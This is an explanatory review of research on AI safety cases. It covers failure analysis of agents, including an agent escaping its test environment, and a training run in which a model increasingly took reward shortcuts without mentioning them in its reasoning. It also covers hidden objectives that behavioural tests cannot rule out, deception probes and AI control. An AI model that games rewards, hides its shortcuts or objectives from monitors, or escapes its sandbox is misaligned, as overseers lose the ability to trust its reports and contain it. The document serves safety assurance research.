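Lee and colleagues, from the Australian research agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, wanted templates that suit many kinds of AI system. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted the parts of a safety case into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. They then combined these into patterns for four recurring problems:

- Developers discover a model's abilities only by testing it.
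- There is no known correct answer to compare the output with.
- The model keeps changing.
- The decision to release it depends on a threshold.

Their case study is a system for evaluating tenders, or bids for government contracts. Experts may disagree about the right score for a tender, so a developer might claim only that the system is no worse than human evaluators. Lee and colleagues note that many of the people or systems used as the baseline were never formally certified. Like the comparison of real and synthetic images in the train study, the claim could hold even if both sides performed equally poorly. A single model may also repeat the same bias in every tender, whereas several people would probably make different mistakes.

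For models that change, Lee and colleagues link claims to current measurements and specify which changes require the team to update the case. If the maintenance assistant moved to a new model version, the team would have to reassess every claim about the quality of its answers. The team could keep the claim that the ordering software requires a manager's approval if that software had not changed.

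An illustrative case study like this can show that the templates fit a real product, but not whether they help people notice missing hazards.

### Failure modes of agents

Pan and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how a system can fail, why, how they would notice, and what would prevent or limit the damage. They sort failures into four levels, illustrated here with the maintenance assistant:

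- **Component:** the model invents a tightening torque for a bolt.
- **Operational loop:** the assistant keeps using a remembered procedure after the manual has changed.
- **Conduct:** it closes a work order without authority.
- **Network and governance:** one agent summarises a fault report for another and leaves out a crucial detail.

Four entries from their analysis show how it works:

| Failure mode | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
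|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Excess permissions, mistaken target | Attempted destructive command | Independent check, human confirmation, undo function |
| Poisoned or outdated memory | Stored information that never expires | Unsupported statements that keep returning | Filters on what enters memory, deletion |
| Information lost between agents | Repeated summaries | Missing critical facts | Fewer handovers, excerpts from the sources |
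| Agent escapes a test | Reduced safeguards, unintended network access | Traffic leaving the test environment | Approved list of targets, automatic isolation |

Gathering evidence can create a hazard, because an agent may escape from the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Pan and colleagues trace such incidents through all four levels, from the agent finding a way out to weak oversight of the test. Realistic tests of agents therefore need their own safety measures, which may make the tests less realistic.

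The FMEA table resembles a hazard-to-evidence mapping, but it has no verifiable requirements or acceptance thresholds. A team could add a requirement with a threshold for unsafe actions, such as "the ordering software blocks all of 2,995 varied attempts to order parts without approval". Pan and colleagues want such actions checked by an independent mechanism that the agent cannot disable, similar to the safety cage around the battery estimator.

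They also recommend measuring how often an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts at the same task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of attempts. The first always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it succeeds eight times out of eight on 90% of tasks. The second has a 90% chance of success in every attempt at any task, so it succeeds eight times out of eight on only about 43% of tasks (0.9⁸). A technician could learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but couldn't predict when the second will fail.

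Using one agent to check another may help less than expected. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, as sensors with a shared weakness can.

None of their three case studies tests an agent. They cover self-driving cars, an image classifier under attack and simulated errors in a car's perception system. The self-driving car study still shows that incident counts alone can mislead. Of the 479 times cars left autonomous mode during road tests in California, Waymo had the most, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had 58 and the highest rate, 0.593. A team that logs an agent's failures therefore also has to log how many hours the agent worked or how many tool calls it made. Pan and colleagues know of no long-term field records of this kind for agents.

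### How training can weaken later evidence

Pan and colleagues list several controls, including checks on a model's written reasoning before it acts. The way a supplier trains the model can make these checks less reliable.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains an example, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning, and looked for signs of shortcuts. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Google found these changes:

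| Quantity | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure caused the fall in mentions.

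The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. They do show how a hazard can enter during modelling and make evidence from monitoring less reliable. If the supplier of the maintenance assistant's model had trained it this way, the railway's monitor would raise fewer alarms, and the railway might record this as evidence of safety. To interpret the alarms, the railway would need to know whether any reward or penalty in training had depended on the written reasoning. This could be a verifiable requirement for the supplier, although the railway would have to trust the answer or find someone with access to the training records.

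### Can tests rule out a hidden objective?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that for some claims, more tests of a model's behaviour will not help. One is the claim that a model has no hidden objective, a goal that it pursues but conceals. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives.
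2. The available evidence is mostly behavioural, so it records what the model does in tests, not what happens inside it.
3. A model that hides an objective during tests can leave the same record as a model that has none.
4. Therefore, a clean test record cannot establish that there is no hidden objective.

The premise about the law is the most open to dispute. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish reports on how they assess catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a report is meaningful only if developers can characterise properties like hidden objectives. They checked only four of their 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments against the primary text. They also acknowledge that legislators may have deliberately asked for a sound process rather than a proven result.

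The premise about evidence is stronger. The outside evaluators they examine work mainly with a model's outputs, though the UK AI Security Institute sometimes gets deeper access.

The premise about identical records holds fully only if the model conceals its objective perfectly. If a model with a hidden objective revealed it in 1% of independent tests, it would get through 299 tests undetected only about 5% of the time, so a clean record would be about 20 times as likely from a model without such an objective. If the model never reveals its objective, a clean record is equally likely from both, regardless of the number of tests. Nobody knows the true rate, and Seth and Sankarapu point to evidence that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A clean record is therefore evidence against clumsy concealment, but it gives no bound that covers skilled concealment.

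Seth and Sankarapu limit their conclusion to claims of this kind. They concede that behavioural tests are often adequate for demographic bias, narrow limits on ability and "specified robustness", which means robustness to a listed set of disturbances. Their argument therefore does not count against testing the track detector in fog or checking whether the maintenance assistant can handle misspelled part names.

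For hidden objectives, Seth and Sankarapu want suppliers to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks the model's internal activations for signs of deception. In an experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If only 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, though, only about 1 in 12 alarms would be correct, even with a probe that caught 95% of deceptive responses. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies deception. They consider this the strongest objection to their proposal and would combine probes with two other methods. If the combination does not work reliably, they think governments should ask for narrower claims.

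The strongest reply to Seth and Sankarapu's main argument is that a safety case does not have to prove that a model has no hidden objective, because engineers can keep the risk tolerable without knowing whether it has one. In an approach called AI control, they assume that the model may be working against them and restrict what it can do. Seth and Sankarapu answer that this limits risk only as long as the restrictions hold, and that laws often require evidence about the model itself.

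That answer matters more to a supplier facing such a law than to the railway. The railway could require a manager to approve every order from the maintenance assistant and test whether the software enforces this. But approving orders would not protect a technician from a wrong brake procedure, because the assistant's answer itself causes the harm. The railway would need a separate check, such as comparing each procedure with the current manual before the technician sees it.
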